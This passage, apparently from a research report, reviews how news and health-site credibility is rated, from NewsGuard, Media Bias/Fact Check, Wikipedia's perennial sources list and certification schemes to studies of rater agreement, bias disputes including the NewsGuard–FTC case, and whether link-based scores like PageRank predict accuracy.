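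Media Bias/Fact Check also publishes a separate credibility rating, which is easily confused with its factual grade. The credibility rating adds up points for the factual grade, political moderation, traffic and having existed for ten years. Suppose a new site has a High factual grade (3 points) and leans slightly left (2 points). With few readers, it totals 5 points and gets Medium Credibility. With more than three million page views a month, it gets 2 more points and reaches High Credibility. Because the rating already counts traffic, it is unsuitable for testing whether popular sites are more accurate.

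Researchers rely heavily on Media Bias/Fact Check's grades. The service cites a 2026 count that found its ratings in 372 scholarly papers. Its current formula applies only to sources it has reviewed or re-reviewed since January 2025, so a dataset may mix grades from two methods. In July 2026, its *About This Data* listed 10,638 factual grades, of which 5,228 were High, 135 were Very High and 1,365 (13%) were Low or Very Low. Users submitted many of the sources, so the 13% isn't an estimate of how common such sources are on the web.

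### How Wikipedia's editors classify sources

The volunteers who write the English Wikipedia don't calculate anything. When they keep disagreeing about whether to cite a source, they argue it out on a public noticeboard. Since 2018 they have summarized the outcomes in Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, which sorts sources into five classes:

- Generally reliable sources have a reputation for checking facts and correcting errors, at least in their own field.
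- Marginal sources are those on which editors couldn't agree, or which they trust only in some circumstances.
- Generally unreliable sources may lack an editorial team, leave errors uncorrected or publish whatever users send in. Editors should normally avoid them, and never use them for information about a living person.
- Deprecated sources are ones that editors have decided, after a formal discussion, to rule out for nearly everything. Software may warn an editor who tries to cite one.
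- Blacklisted sources are ones that people have abused persistently, usually by spamming links to them. Software blocks any attempt to add a link.

Blacklisting is therefore mostly a measure against spam, and a researcher who treated it as the lowest grade for accuracy would be misreading it.

A source gets onto the list after two significant discussions or one formal "request for comment". An editor closes a request for comment by summarizing what the participants concluded, and only a newer request can overturn that conclusion. An ordinary discussion can count as significant if as few as two editors give their view of the source, so some entries are based on far more debate than others. A source's absence from the list doesn't indicate whether it is reliable. Editors may never have discussed it because it is obviously excellent or obviously terrible, or because nobody has tried to cite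 it.

The main advantage of this method is that editors can make distinctions that a single score can't express. They consider the New York Post marginal on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. They judge the technology site CNET separately over three periods. They consider it generally reliable until a new owner took over in October 2020, have no consensus on the next two years, and consider it generally unreliable since November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. These distinctions partly address the problem that a rating covers a whole domain while a reader wants to know about one claim.

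The disadvantage is that nobody can reproduce the judgment. Wikipedia's editors cite false stories and missing corrections, but also a source's reputation, and the outcome depends on who takes part and what persuades them. In 2017 they barred the Daily Mail as a source in most cases, citing poor fact-checking and fabrication. NewsGuard, by contrast, withdrew its finding that the paper's website repeatedly published false content, Nieman Lab reported. Critics have accused Wikipedia's editors and both rating services of political bias.

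### Certificates for how a newsroom works

NewsGuard and Wikipedia's editors don't need a publisher's permission to judge a source. Certificates require the publisher to apply, and the certifier reviews how the newsroom operates but doesn't check whether its stories are true.

The largest of these schemes is the Journalism Trust Initiative, which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders started. It is based on a standard, *Journalism Trust Initiative* (2019), a workshop agreement from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). Capacity4dev's *Brochure* credits the standard to 130 media organisations, journalists' associations, companies and others. Reporters Without Borders' *The public consultation* says the scheme deals with the process, or "manufacturing" level, of journalism.

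Under the Journalism Trust Initiative, an outlet first answers 130 questions on topics such as its owners, its income, how it corrects errors and how it handles conflicts of interest. This takes a couple of hours. The outlet can then publish its answers as a transparency report. To get a certificate, it must also hire an outside firm to audit it, which takes one to three months. An auditor can confirm that a newspaper has a procedure for correcting errors without finding out how many errors it prints.

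Outlets seeking Journalism Trust Initiative certification pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep their clients happy. As a safeguard, the auditors are themselves checked. AAM's *Promoting trust in journalism*, for example, explains that AAM, an American auditing firm, needed accreditation from a national board before it could certify anyone. NewsGuard takes no money from the sites it rates, because it considers this a serious conflict of interest, and earns its revenue from subscriptions and data licensing.

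The Journalism Trust Initiative says more than 2,600 outlets in 135 countries use its standard, but most of them haven't published their reports (more than 900 have). An outlet that uses the standard may only have filled in the questionnaire, so a reader who wants outside confirmation can look for the certificate.

The Trust Project, which the journalist Sally Lehrman founded, concentrates on what readers can see on the page. Its members, more than 300 outlets by the end of 2025, display eight "trust indicators":

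- the outlet's standards, ownership and funding
- the reporter's background and expertise
- whether the piece is news, opinion, analysis or advertising
- the sources behind it
- how the reporters went about it
- whether they used local knowledge
- whether the outlet seeks out diverse voices
- how readers can respond

Members also put this information into the page's code so that search engines and social networks can read it. The Trust Project decides who qualifies. It publishes the standards but doesn't name the outlets that failed or release the scores of those that passed, so outsiders can't compare the two groups. In 2018 the publisher of the Daily Mirror reported that readers' trust rose by 8% after it adopted the indicators, a figure that measures perceived credibility rather than accuracy.

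Trust.txt, from the non-profit group JournalList, shows only who is connected with whom. A publisher puts a small text file at a fixed address on its site, such as example.org/trust.txt, that lists the associations it belongs to, the other sites it controls and its social media accounts. An association puts up a similar file listing its members. If a site claims to belong to a state press association, a program can check whether the association's file lists the site. A fake newspaper can't pass this check by naming the association in its own file, because it can't add itself to the association's list.

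No inspector checks a membership claim, and it remains unconfirmed unless both the source and the association make it. The value of a match depends on the association's membership standards, so it means more if the association expels members who invent stories than if it accepts anyone who pays the fee.

### Two checklists for health sites

Health information has its own instruments, and later studies have compared two of them with checked medical content. The simpler one comes from a 1997 editorial in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, which proposed four benchmarks for medical pages:

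- Authorship: the page names its authors and gives their affiliations and credentials.
- Attribution: it lists its references and sources.
- Disclosure: it reveals who owns the site, who sponsors it and any conflicts of interest.
- Currency: it gives the dates when someone posted and updated the content.

Researchers apply the JAMA benchmarks themselves, as no organization certifies pages against them. They usually give one point for each benchmark, so a page scores between 0 and 4. This takes only a few minutes and no medical knowledge, which helps to explain why the benchmarks are so popular. But because scorers don't check the medical advice, a page can score 4 when that advice is wrong. For example, a named doctor could recommend a useless cancer cure on a dated page that lists some references and discloses that he owns the clinic. A correct but anonymous and undated leaflet with no references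 might score 0 or 1. A page can earn the currency point with any date, so one from 2009 can still earn it even if its advice is long obsolete.

Scorers also have to decide cases that the benchmarks leave open. If a page lists its author as "medical team", one researcher may award the authorship point and another may not. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the researchers settled such cases the same way.

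The other instrument is the HONcode, which the Health On the Net Foundation, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, introduced in 1996. A site that followed its eight principles could display a seal:

- Authority: give the authors' qualifications.
- Complementarity: support the relationship between patient and doctor, and don't try to replace it.
- Privacy: keep visitors' personal data confidential.
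- Attribution: cite sources, and date the pages.
- Justifiability: back up claims about treatments and products with balanced evidence.
- Transparency: present information clearly and give contact details.
- Financial disclosure: identify who funds the site.
- Advertising policy: separate advertising from editorial content.

Justifiability is the only criterion that comes close to testing whether the content is right, and a reviewer could confirm that a site offered evidence without judging whether the evidence was sound. Privacy is worth having, but there is no obvious reason why a site that protects its visitors' data would be more accurate about asthma.

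Unlike a JAMA score, the seal required a site to apply and pass a review by the foundation, which then rechecked it periodically for compliance. A visitor could click on the seal to reach a certificate on the foundation's own website, which made a copied image easy to spot. The foundation closed in December 2022. Old pages may still carry the seal, but nobody checks them any more, and visitors can no longer use the certificate to tell whether a site earned the seal or copied it.

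## Do different signals and ratings agree with one another?

NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Wikipedia's editors all judge news sites, but they use different criteria and weigh them differently. If they still rank the sites in much the same order, a researcher can use any of them and expect similar results. Otherwise, a study's findings may depend on which ratings the researcher used.

### Six sets of expert ratings

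Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sources of ratings, which together cover 11,520 domains:

- NewsGuard had rated 8,178 domains.
- Lasser and others had combined existing lists of problematic sites into ratings for 4,767.
- Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings covered 3,216.
- The Iffy index, a list of unreliable sites, had 1,388.
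- Ad Fontes Media, a company whose analysts rate individual articles, had 283 ratings that anyone could see for free.
- Eight professional fact-checkers had said how much they trusted each of 60 sites.

Lin and colleagues rescaled each set of ratings so that 0 was the lowest quality and 1 the highest, then calculated the correlation between every pair of sets. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. The correlation between NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check was 0.81 across the 1,691 domains they had in common. The last column of the table below is a merged score, explained later. The table has dashes because NewsGuard allowed Lin and colleagues to publish only five of its ratings.

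| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | – | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Raw Story | – | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
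| Newsmax | – | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

All four raters put the New York Times above Fox News, and Fox News above Breitbart. But the fact-checkers gave Common Dreams, a left-wing site, almost the lowest possible score, while Media Bias/Fact Check put it close to the big newspapers.

The Iffy index seems to agree least with the other ratings. Its correlation with the merged score is 0.43, while every other set's is at least 0.67. The index lists only bad sites, so Lin and colleagues counted the other 10,132 domains as good, whether or not anyone had reviewed them. This gave a perfect 1 to What Does It Mean, a site the fact-checkers scored at 0. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how Lin and colleagues filled the gaps rather than from differences of opinion.

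Two raters whose scores correlate highly can still fail different sites. The fact-checkers scored 80% of their sites below 0.60, the cutoff that many researchers borrow from NewsGuard, while Ad Fontes scored only 29% of its sites below it. They rated different sites, which explains some of the gap, but Lin and colleagues warn that the scales aren't equivalent. Two studies that apply the same cutoff to different ratings could therefore report very different amounts of misinformation.

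### Merging the ratings

Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings into one score per domain. They first filled in each domain's missing ratings with predictions based on the ratings it did have (imputation). Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of ratings that captured the most variation between domains. This combination captured 68% of the variation. Reuters scored highest, at 1.00, and the health site Natural News lowest, at 0.00.

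The 68% probably overstates how far the six sources agree. Of the 16 columns of ratings in the analysis, 13 came from just three sources, and some were averages or minimums of others, so they were bound to correlate. Lin and colleagues also produced several versions of the filled-in data and kept the one in which the raters correlated most strongly. Their method recovered missing ratings fairly well in simulations, but the fact-checkers rated only 60 of the 11,520 domains, so about 99.5% of the "fact-checker" scores in the filled-in data are predictions.

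The merged score also includes ratings of political bias from Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes, so a site can score lower for being one-sided even if everything it publishes is true. This makes the merged score a poor measure of accuracy, though penalizing bias may be reasonable in a measure of quality.

### Two raters and 31 Italian news sites

*A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022) examines which criteria raters disagree about, something a correlation doesn't show. It compares NewsGuard's results for 31 Italian news sites with those of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that estimates the risk of a news site carrying disinformation. Pratelli and Petrocchi had helped to score the Italian sites for GDI.

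NewsGuard passed 27 sites and GDI passed 20. Both passed the same 20 and both failed the same four, so they agreed on 24 of the 31, or 77%. That sounds better than it is. Because most sites pass, two raters who handed out 27 and 20 passes at random would agree about 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is

(0.774 − 0.608) ÷ (1 − 0.608) ≈ 0.42,

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All seven disagreements were over sites that NewsGuard passed and GDI failed, so GDI may simply be stricter. Pratelli and Petrocchi kept each organization's own threshold, 60 for NewsGuard and 50 for GDI, and a different choice would have changed the count.

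They also matched up the criteria by comparing the definitions. GDI has 15, and all but one of them (a policy on readers' comments) corresponded at least loosely to something in NewsGuard's nine. Some were virtually identical, such as the two tests for misleading headlines. Others overlapped only in part. GDI checks whether another reliable outlet covered the same event, for example, and Pratelli and Petrocchi counted that as a weak match for NewsGuard's test for false content. They then worked out how often the matching criteria led to the same result:

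| NewsGuard's test | Sites rated the same on GDI's matching criteria |
|---|---|
| News and opinion | 100% |
| Headlines | 97% |
| Responsible gathering | 94% |
| Content creators | 84% |
| False content | 71% |
| Corrections | 52% |
| Ownership and financing | 32% |
| Advertising labels | 23% |
| Who is in charge | 16% |

One would expect raters to agree more on whether a site names its owner, which is a matter of fact, than on whether it reports fairly, which takes judgment. Pratelli and Petrocchi also found it odd that the result was the opposite. They suggest that the disclosure criteria often matched only in part, that computer scientists did the GDI scoring while NewsGuard may have used journalists, and that the sites may have changed between the two reviews.

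The high agreement at the top of the table may also be less impressive than it looks. The outlets rated were leading national and local ones, and if nearly all of them passed the headline test with both raters, 97% agreement is weak evidence that the raters could spot a deceptive headline. The low agreement at the bottom matters for testing disclosure as a trust signal, because a researcher could get different results from NewsGuard's and GDI's records of what each outlet discloses.

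### Science Feedback's consensus scores

Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* take Lin and colleagues' idea further, to 24,118 domains in more than 100 countries. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organization, collected dozens of existing lists. To get in, a list had to meet at least three of five conditions:

- it uses a transparent and uniform method
- it gives reasons for each rating
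- identifiable experts publish it
- other reputable sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, use it
- its makers have committed to being non-partisan, and no evidence shows that they broke the commitment

None of these conditions requires testing the list against checked facts. A list could also be included by meeting the last three without explaining its method or its individual ratings.

Science Feedback converts each list to scores from 0 to 1 and takes a simple average of the scores for each domain. The conversion takes some judgment. Every site on a blacklist from the Italian fact-checkers Bufale.net gets 0, and every university in the Shanghai ranking gets 1, on the assumption that leading universities publish credible information. A Serbian list of media that publish "reports of questionable truthfulness" gets 0.25.

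For lists that contain fact-checks of individual pages, a domain loses points for each page found to contain misinformation and gains points for each credible one. Science Feedback divides the total by the site's monthly visitors because fact-checkers examine popular sites more closely. This improves on Media Bias/Fact Check's formula, which doesn't adjust for popularity, but visitor numbers are only a rough guide to how many of a site's stories have been checked. If two sites have the same ten false stories and one has ten times as many visitors, the more popular site's penalty is a tenth as large.

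Science Feedback suggests that future versions could give less weight to raters who are usually far from the consensus. This would help if those raters are careless, but it would also penalize a rater who is right when most others are wrong, and readers can't distinguish the two cases from the scores alone.

### Agreement between different kinds of signal

The comparisons so far are between people who set out to judge whole news sites. Agreement is weaker between signals of different kinds.

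*Readability and Quality of Online Information on Osteoarthritis* (Murray et al., 2019) scored 37 websites on the four JAMA benchmarks and found a correlation of −0.004 between a site's score and its position in search results. With only 37 sites, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.32, so the study rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. All the sites came from search results, so the study can't show whether search engines had already filtered out worse ones.

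Checklists agree better with one another. *What Do Evaluation Instruments Tell Us About the Quality of Complementary Medicine Information on the Internet?* (Breckons and colleagues, 2008) applied 12 of them to 12 sites about complementary medicine and breast cancer. Ten of the 12 checklists agreed on how to rank the sites, even though the shortest had four questions and the longest 43, so a long checklist may not add much to a short one. This agreement is less surprising given that checklists tend to include similar questions, such as who wrote the page and when.

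*Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (Bhuiyan et al., 2020) found only poor to moderate correlations between signals in individual news articles and experts' ratings of the articles' credibility. The experts didn't fully agree with one another either, and the journalists and scientists among them applied different criteria.

Weak agreement between signals can be useful, because a second signal that always matched the first would add nothing. A reader who already has a NewsGuard score may therefore learn more from a different kind of signal than from another rating service. But the second signal must also be related to accuracy, since even random ratings would disagree with NewsGuard about half the time.

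### Does agreement mean that the raters are right?

Lin and colleagues think their raters' agreement suggests real differences in journalistic standards. That is plausible, and disagreement would be more worrying, but a high correlation can have other causes.

Raters may share criteria that have little to do with accuracy. For instance, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check both reward sites for disclosing their owners and authors. If accuracy were the only thing connecting two raters' scores, the correlation between them would be the product of each one's correlation with accuracy. A correlation of 0.81 would then require each rater's scores to correlate with accuracy at about 0.9. If each correlated with accuracy at only 0.5, accuracy would account for a correlation of 0.25, and the rest would come from something else the raters have in common.

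Ratings may also rely on one another or on the same evidence. The Iffy index consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated as having low credibility, so it is hardly independent of those ratings. Ad Fontes contributes to both Lin and colleagues' merged scores and Science Feedback's, so the two would agree to some extent even if Ad Fontes were wrong. NewsGuard's false-content test has counted falsehoods identified by people outside the company, and Media Bias/Fact Check counts failed fact checks. A single mistaken fact check could therefore lower a site's score with both.

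Finally, raters may agree mainly on the easy cases. The 60 sites that the fact-checkers rated included 20 mainstream outlets and 18 that published fake news, and almost anyone who follows the news could tell most of those apart. Correlations shrink when the sites are more alike. Suppose that the relationship between NewsGuard's scores and Media Bias/Fact Check's is a straight line with the same scatter all the way along. Among sites whose NewsGuard scores vary half as much as in the full sample, the correlation would fall from 0.81 to

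0.5 × 0.81 ÷ √(1 − 0.81² + 0.5² × 0.81²) ≈ 0.57.

Raters are less likely to agree on the sites where readers most need help, those whose reliability falls between that of Reuters and Natural News.

To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to check claims without using the ratings. They could take a random sample of claims from each site, including many middling sites, and have fact-checkers judge the claims blind. If the raters agree because they are all detecting accuracy, their scores should be only weakly correlated among sites with the same measured error rate. If the seven Italian sites that only NewsGuard passed turned out to be as accurate as the 20 that both raters passed, GDI was too strict, at least about accuracy.

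Checking enough claims to compare sites' accuracy would be a lot of work. A sample of 100 claims from a site where 5% are false would usually contain anywhere from one to nine errors, so telling that site from one where 8% are false would take many more claims per site.

### The charge of political bias

Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are unbiased, because they could all lean the same way, as many American conservatives allege. Raters decide which falsehoods are serious, which headlines are misleading and when opinion is mixed into the news. Fact-checkers decide which claims to check. If most of these people share a political outlook, small leanings at each step could add up to a large gap in scores even if everyone is honest, and the raters would still agree with one another. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias common to all their sources would remain in the merged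 scores.

Sibarium (2026) criticizes NewsGuard in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, an article for the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site. He reports that NewsGuard rates China Daily, a Chinese state-controlled newspaper, as more than twice as reliable as the conservative channel Newsmax. He also points out that Steven Brill, a NewsGuard co-founder, suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a "hoax". Other newspapers later confirmed that at least some of the emails on the laptop were genuine. Since 2023 NewsGuard has offered its ratings to AI companies, so any bias in them could now reach people who have never heard of NewsGuard.

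Brill's remark reflects one man's judgment in one case. The China Daily comparison is harder to dismiss, because NewsGuard awards points for practices such as labelling advertisements and naming editors, which a state newspaper can do while leaving out whatever its government wants left out. Even someone who thinks Newsmax deserves its score might hesitate to use China Daily's score to judge how far to trust its coverage of China.

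NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about low ratings. It gives Fox News a much higher score than Newsmax, which suggests that it doesn't simply mark down conservative outlets. In mid-2024, Fox News and the left-wing magazine Mother Jones both scored 69.5.

The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, studied NewsGuard's ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries. ScienceBlog's *Fact-Checker Bias Claims Debunked* reports that the researchers found no evidence of bias against conservative outlets, either in which sites NewsGuard rates or in how it scores them. Right-leaning American sources did score lower, but Lühring, one of the researchers, explains that small, highly partisan sites tend to lack the editorial practices and transparency that NewsGuard rewards.

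This explanation is plausible, but it takes NewsGuard's criteria as given. It can't show that NewsGuard's analysts apply them evenly, or that sites that fail them get more facts wrong.

Ad Fontes is a better check, because at least three analysts with a balance of left, right and center views rate each article. In Lin and colleagues' examples, its scores for Fox News and Breitbart are within 0.04 of NewsGuard's, and its score for the New York Times is also higher than both. This counts against the idea that left-leaning raters invented the order. But the gap between the New York Times and Fox News is 0.20 on Ad Fontes's scale and 0.43 on NewsGuard's. Three sites on two different scales are weak evidence, but a milder version of the charge could still be true, that the order is right but the gap is too wide.

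Among the partisan sites in the table, the fact-checkers in the same study rated Common Dreams and Raw Story lowest. Both sites are on the left, so expert raters don't always favor the left. The blind fact-check described above would provide stronger evidence than any of these comparisons, if the researchers sampled enough sites from each side.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The accusation has also become a legal dispute between NewsGuard and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law. Advertisers use NewsGuard's ratings to avoid unreliable sites, and the FTC suspects that advertising agencies illegally agreed to deny some publishers advertising revenue. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, wrote that NewsGuard and GDI had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media.

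In May 2025, the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records going back to 2018, including records of its methods and communications, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. That September, the FTC (2025) approved the advertising group Omnicom's purchase of its rival IPG on the condition that Omnicom not withhold advertising from publishers over their politics unless a client specifically asked it to. NewsGuard argues that this effectively barred Omnicom from using its ratings.

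NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, after producing more than 41,000 pages of documents. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) said the FTC had designed the demand to "burden and bleed" it, and called the Omnicom condition a blacklist. It accused the FTC of violating the First Amendment by punishing the company for its journalism.

In March, Ferguson answered in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the FTC was investigating possible boycotts and had not singled out NewsGuard, since it was one of 17 organizations with demands still outstanding. He said his earlier statements expressed ordinary enforcement priorities. He noted that NewsGuard hadn't claimed to have changed anything it published because of the demand.

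In April the FTC and several states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding on shared "brand safety" standards that targeted misinformation. The agencies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* reports. The settlement bars them from steering advertising based on views on "the veracity of news reporting" or adherence to journalistic standards unless the advertiser explicitly requests it. NewsGuard blamed lobbying by Newsmax, which it said was upset about scoring lower than Fox News, according to MediaPost's *FTC*. With a similar order against Havas, all six of the largest agencies are now under such FTC terms.

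The FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records on April 16, saying the settlement had made them unnecessary. NewsGuard said the settlement worsened the harm by cutting the company off from more potential customers. A federal judge then refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continues, finding that NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) summarizes NewsGuard's argument that the FTC is restricting the company's speech by imposing a financial burden.

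The appeals court in Washington heard the case on October 6, 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the company had suffered. The court had apparently not ruled by early December. It can decide whether the FTC broke the law without deciding whether NewsGuard's ratings are fair.

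## Do sites with more links publish more accurate information?

In the early 2000s, anyone who installed Google's browser toolbar could see a rough version of a page's PageRank, a link-based score, as a whole number from 0 to 10. Health researchers used it to check whether well-linked sites gave better medical information. Google no longer shows these scores, so the studies that come closest to testing accuracy are more than 20 years old. Recent studies cover far more sites, but they compare links with ratings of news sites rather than with checked facts.

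### Depression websites in 2003

Griffiths and Christensen (2005), in *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers*, randomly picked 24 websites about depression from a hand-compiled web directory, three for each toolbar score from 0 to 7, the highest score in that directory. They saved copies in April 2003 and compared each site with a treatment guideline from the Centre for Evidence-Based Mental Health in Oxford, giving it one point for each of 20 statements in the guideline that it agreed with.

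The correlation between PageRank and the guideline score was 0.59. With only 24 sites, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.80, so the study is decent evidence of a relationship but not of its strength. The study also chose equal numbers of sites at every level of PageRank, which gives a higher correlation than one would expect among the first ten search results, for example, because most of those have plenty of links. Even the better sites were not good, and the average score across all sites was 3.6 out of 20.

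Three people with a history of depression but no professional training also rated the sites using DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging information about treatments that has 15 questions and an overall grade. Their ratings correlated with the guideline score at 0.62, so checking the toolbar predicted that score about as well as having them complete a long questionnaire. Health professionals using the same questionnaire did better, at 0.80.

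Griffiths and Christensen also compared the guideline scores of sites with and without certain features:

| Feature | Sites with it | Average score with it | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial board | 6 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Health professional involved | 9 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Disclaimer | 10 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Registration needed to see everything | 6 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Privacy policy | 9 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
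| Covers more than depression | 8 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Run by an organization, not an individual | 11 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Collects personal information | 7 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Promotes products or services | 10 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

The last two differences are small enough to be chance. The disclaimer result is odd, because anyone can add a sentence saying that a website is no substitute for a doctor without improving the advice. A more likely explanation is that organizations have both lawyers who want disclaimers and clinicians who know the evidence. Organizations may also attract more links. If so, PageRank partly indicated whether an organization ran the site, and readers who already know that a hospital runs a site would learn less from its PageRank. Griffiths and Christensen had too few sites to separate these effects.

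### Six sites with a score of zero

The follow-up study had a less clear result. In *Automated Assessment of the Quality of Depression Websites*, Griffiths, Tang and colleagues (2005) listed 208 depression sites from three directories in September 2004 and randomly picked six from each of five PageRank bands: 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. Individuals ran 17 of the 30 sites and organizations ran 12; it was unclear who ran the other one. Six sites had an editorial board, 16 involved a health professional and 19 promoted products or services. Two raters scored the sites on the same 20 statements, and the average score was 5.9.

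| Compared with the guideline score | Sites | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank, all sites | 30 | 0.23 |
| PageRank, without the zeros | 24 | 0.61 |
| A score computed from the text | 29 | 0.85 |

With all 30 sites included, the correlation between PageRank and guideline score is weak enough to be chance. Among the 24 sites with a PageRank above zero, more links went with better content. The other six weakened the correlation because they didn't fit that trend. Extending the trend down to a PageRank of zero would predict a guideline score of about zero, but the published averages, spreads and correlations imply that these six sites scored above average, probably about 8 out of 20, compared with a little over 5 for the others. Their effect was large because they were at the end of the scale, where points that don't fit a trend weaken a correlation most.

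Griffiths and colleagues justified the second analysis by noting that some people in SEO regarded a score of zero as a special case. A site could presumably get a zero because hardly anyone linked to it, because it was too new for Google to have scored it, or because Google was penalizing it for spam. Only the last is much reason to doubt what the site says about antidepressants.

The 0.61 correlation is relevant to comparing two sites that both have some links, while the 0.23 is more relevant to deciding whether to dismiss an obscure site. The first study found a correlation of 0.59 even with three unlinked sites included, so such sites don't always weaken the correlation, but samples of three and six are too small to show what unlinked sites are usually like.

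The text-based score came from a program that learned which words and phrases were common in 110 good pages about depression and rare in about 3,000 other pages. It scored each site by how many of the site's pages matched these terms and how closely. Adding PageRank to this score didn't improve the prediction. But the program's list of terms was just long enough to include the name of every treatment that an earlier review had found effective, and a site that discusses many treatments has more chances to agree with the guideline. The program would therefore do well partly by measuring how much a site covered.

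### Covering more and getting less wrong

As a measure of accuracy, the guideline score has the same weakness. A site gets a point for each of 20 statements it agrees with, such as "Antidepressants are not addictive" and "Exercise can be effective", but loses nothing for saying something false. A careful site only about exercise might score 1 even if every sentence on it is true, while a broader site that agrees with 12 of the statements would score 12 even if it also sells a worthless cure.

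Large sites cover more treatments and probably attract more links, so PageRank could correlate with the guideline score even if well-linked sites made just as many mistakes per page. The score is still useful, because someone choosing a treatment needs to hear about all the effective ones, but leaving most of them out is a different fault from giving false information.

*Consumer health information on the Internet about carpal tunnel syndrome* (Frické, Fallis and colleagues, 2005) comes closer to testing accuracy, although it too combined accuracy with completeness. Orthopedic surgeons judged 116 websites about carpal tunnel syndrome, a common nerve problem in the wrist, and the researchers tested 29 features that might indicate accuracy. A high toolbar score for the site's main page and a large number of incoming links both indicated accuracy. The researchers had expected links to work somewhat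 like citations in medical journals, where heavily cited articles tend to have better methods. The study covered nearly five times as many sites as the first depression study and is probably the best early evidence in favor of links.

For breast cancer sites, however, the answer seems to be no. In *Breast cancer on the world wide web*, Meric, Bernstam and colleagues (2002) took Google's top 200 results for "breast cancer" and divided them into more and less popular sites, using Google's ranking and two counts of incoming links. By Google's ranking, the more popular sites were more likely to cover current clinical trials (27% compared with 12%), the results of trials (12% and 3%) and coping with the disease emotionally (48% and 23%). But they were no more likely to name their authors, give references, date their pages or disclose who was behind them. Meric and colleagues concluded that popularity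 was related to the type of content and not to its quality.

"Quality" here means roughly the four JAMA benchmarks, which a page can meet while giving bad advice. The study therefore shows that two kinds of trust signal were unrelated, which is weak evidence about whether popular sites were more accurate. All the sites were in Google's top 200, so the comparison mostly left out sites with hardly any links.

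The same researchers did check medical accuracy in *Quality and accuracy of breast cancer information on the World Wide Web*, a 2001 abstract covering the 184 sites they could open. They found inaccurate information on 13% of the commercial sites, 3% of those belonging to universities, medical centers or governments, and none of the non-profit ones. That is about 12 inaccurate sites in all. If popularity made no difference, we would expect about six each in the more and less popular halves, so only a large difference between the halves would stand out from chance.

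*Readability and Quality of Online Information on Osteoarthritis* found almost no correlation between a site's position in search results and its DISCERN score (0.05), and even less with its JAMA score. However, search rank depends on much more than links.

### How many sites link, and which ones

A simple count of links gives equal weight to links from Reuters and a hoax site, and even PageRank gives the hoax site's link more weight if the hoax site is better linked. TrustRank partly avoids this by starting from hand-picked good sites. A newer method also starts from known bad sites, so a link can count against the site that receives it.

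Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, processed 103 million news articles in many languages, collected in August of each year from 2019 to 2022, and recorded which sites linked to which. They kept only the English-language part, which had 17,057 sources and 909,354 connections. They took labels for some of the sources from Media Bias/Fact Check, Wikipedia's list, NewsGuard and published lists of fake news sites. They gave sources known to be reliable +1, those known to be unreliable or mixed −1, and the rest 0.

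They tried several ways of spreading these labels along the links. In one of the best, a site's new score is

its own label + γ × the sum, over all the sites linking to it, of (share of that site's links that go to it × that site's score)

Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much reliability passes along a link. Burdisso and colleagues got their best results with values from 0.15 to 0.3.

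Suppose there are three sites. A is known to be reliable, B is known to be unreliable, and nobody has rated C. A sends 80% of its links to C and 20% to B. B sends half its links to C and half to A, and C links only to A. The scores start out equal to the labels, so A has 1, B has −1 and C has 0. With γ at 0.3, one update gives

A = 1 + 0.3 × (0.5 × (−1) + 1 × 0) = 0.85

B = −1 + 0.3 × (0.2 × 1) = −0.94

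C = 0 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1)) = 0.09

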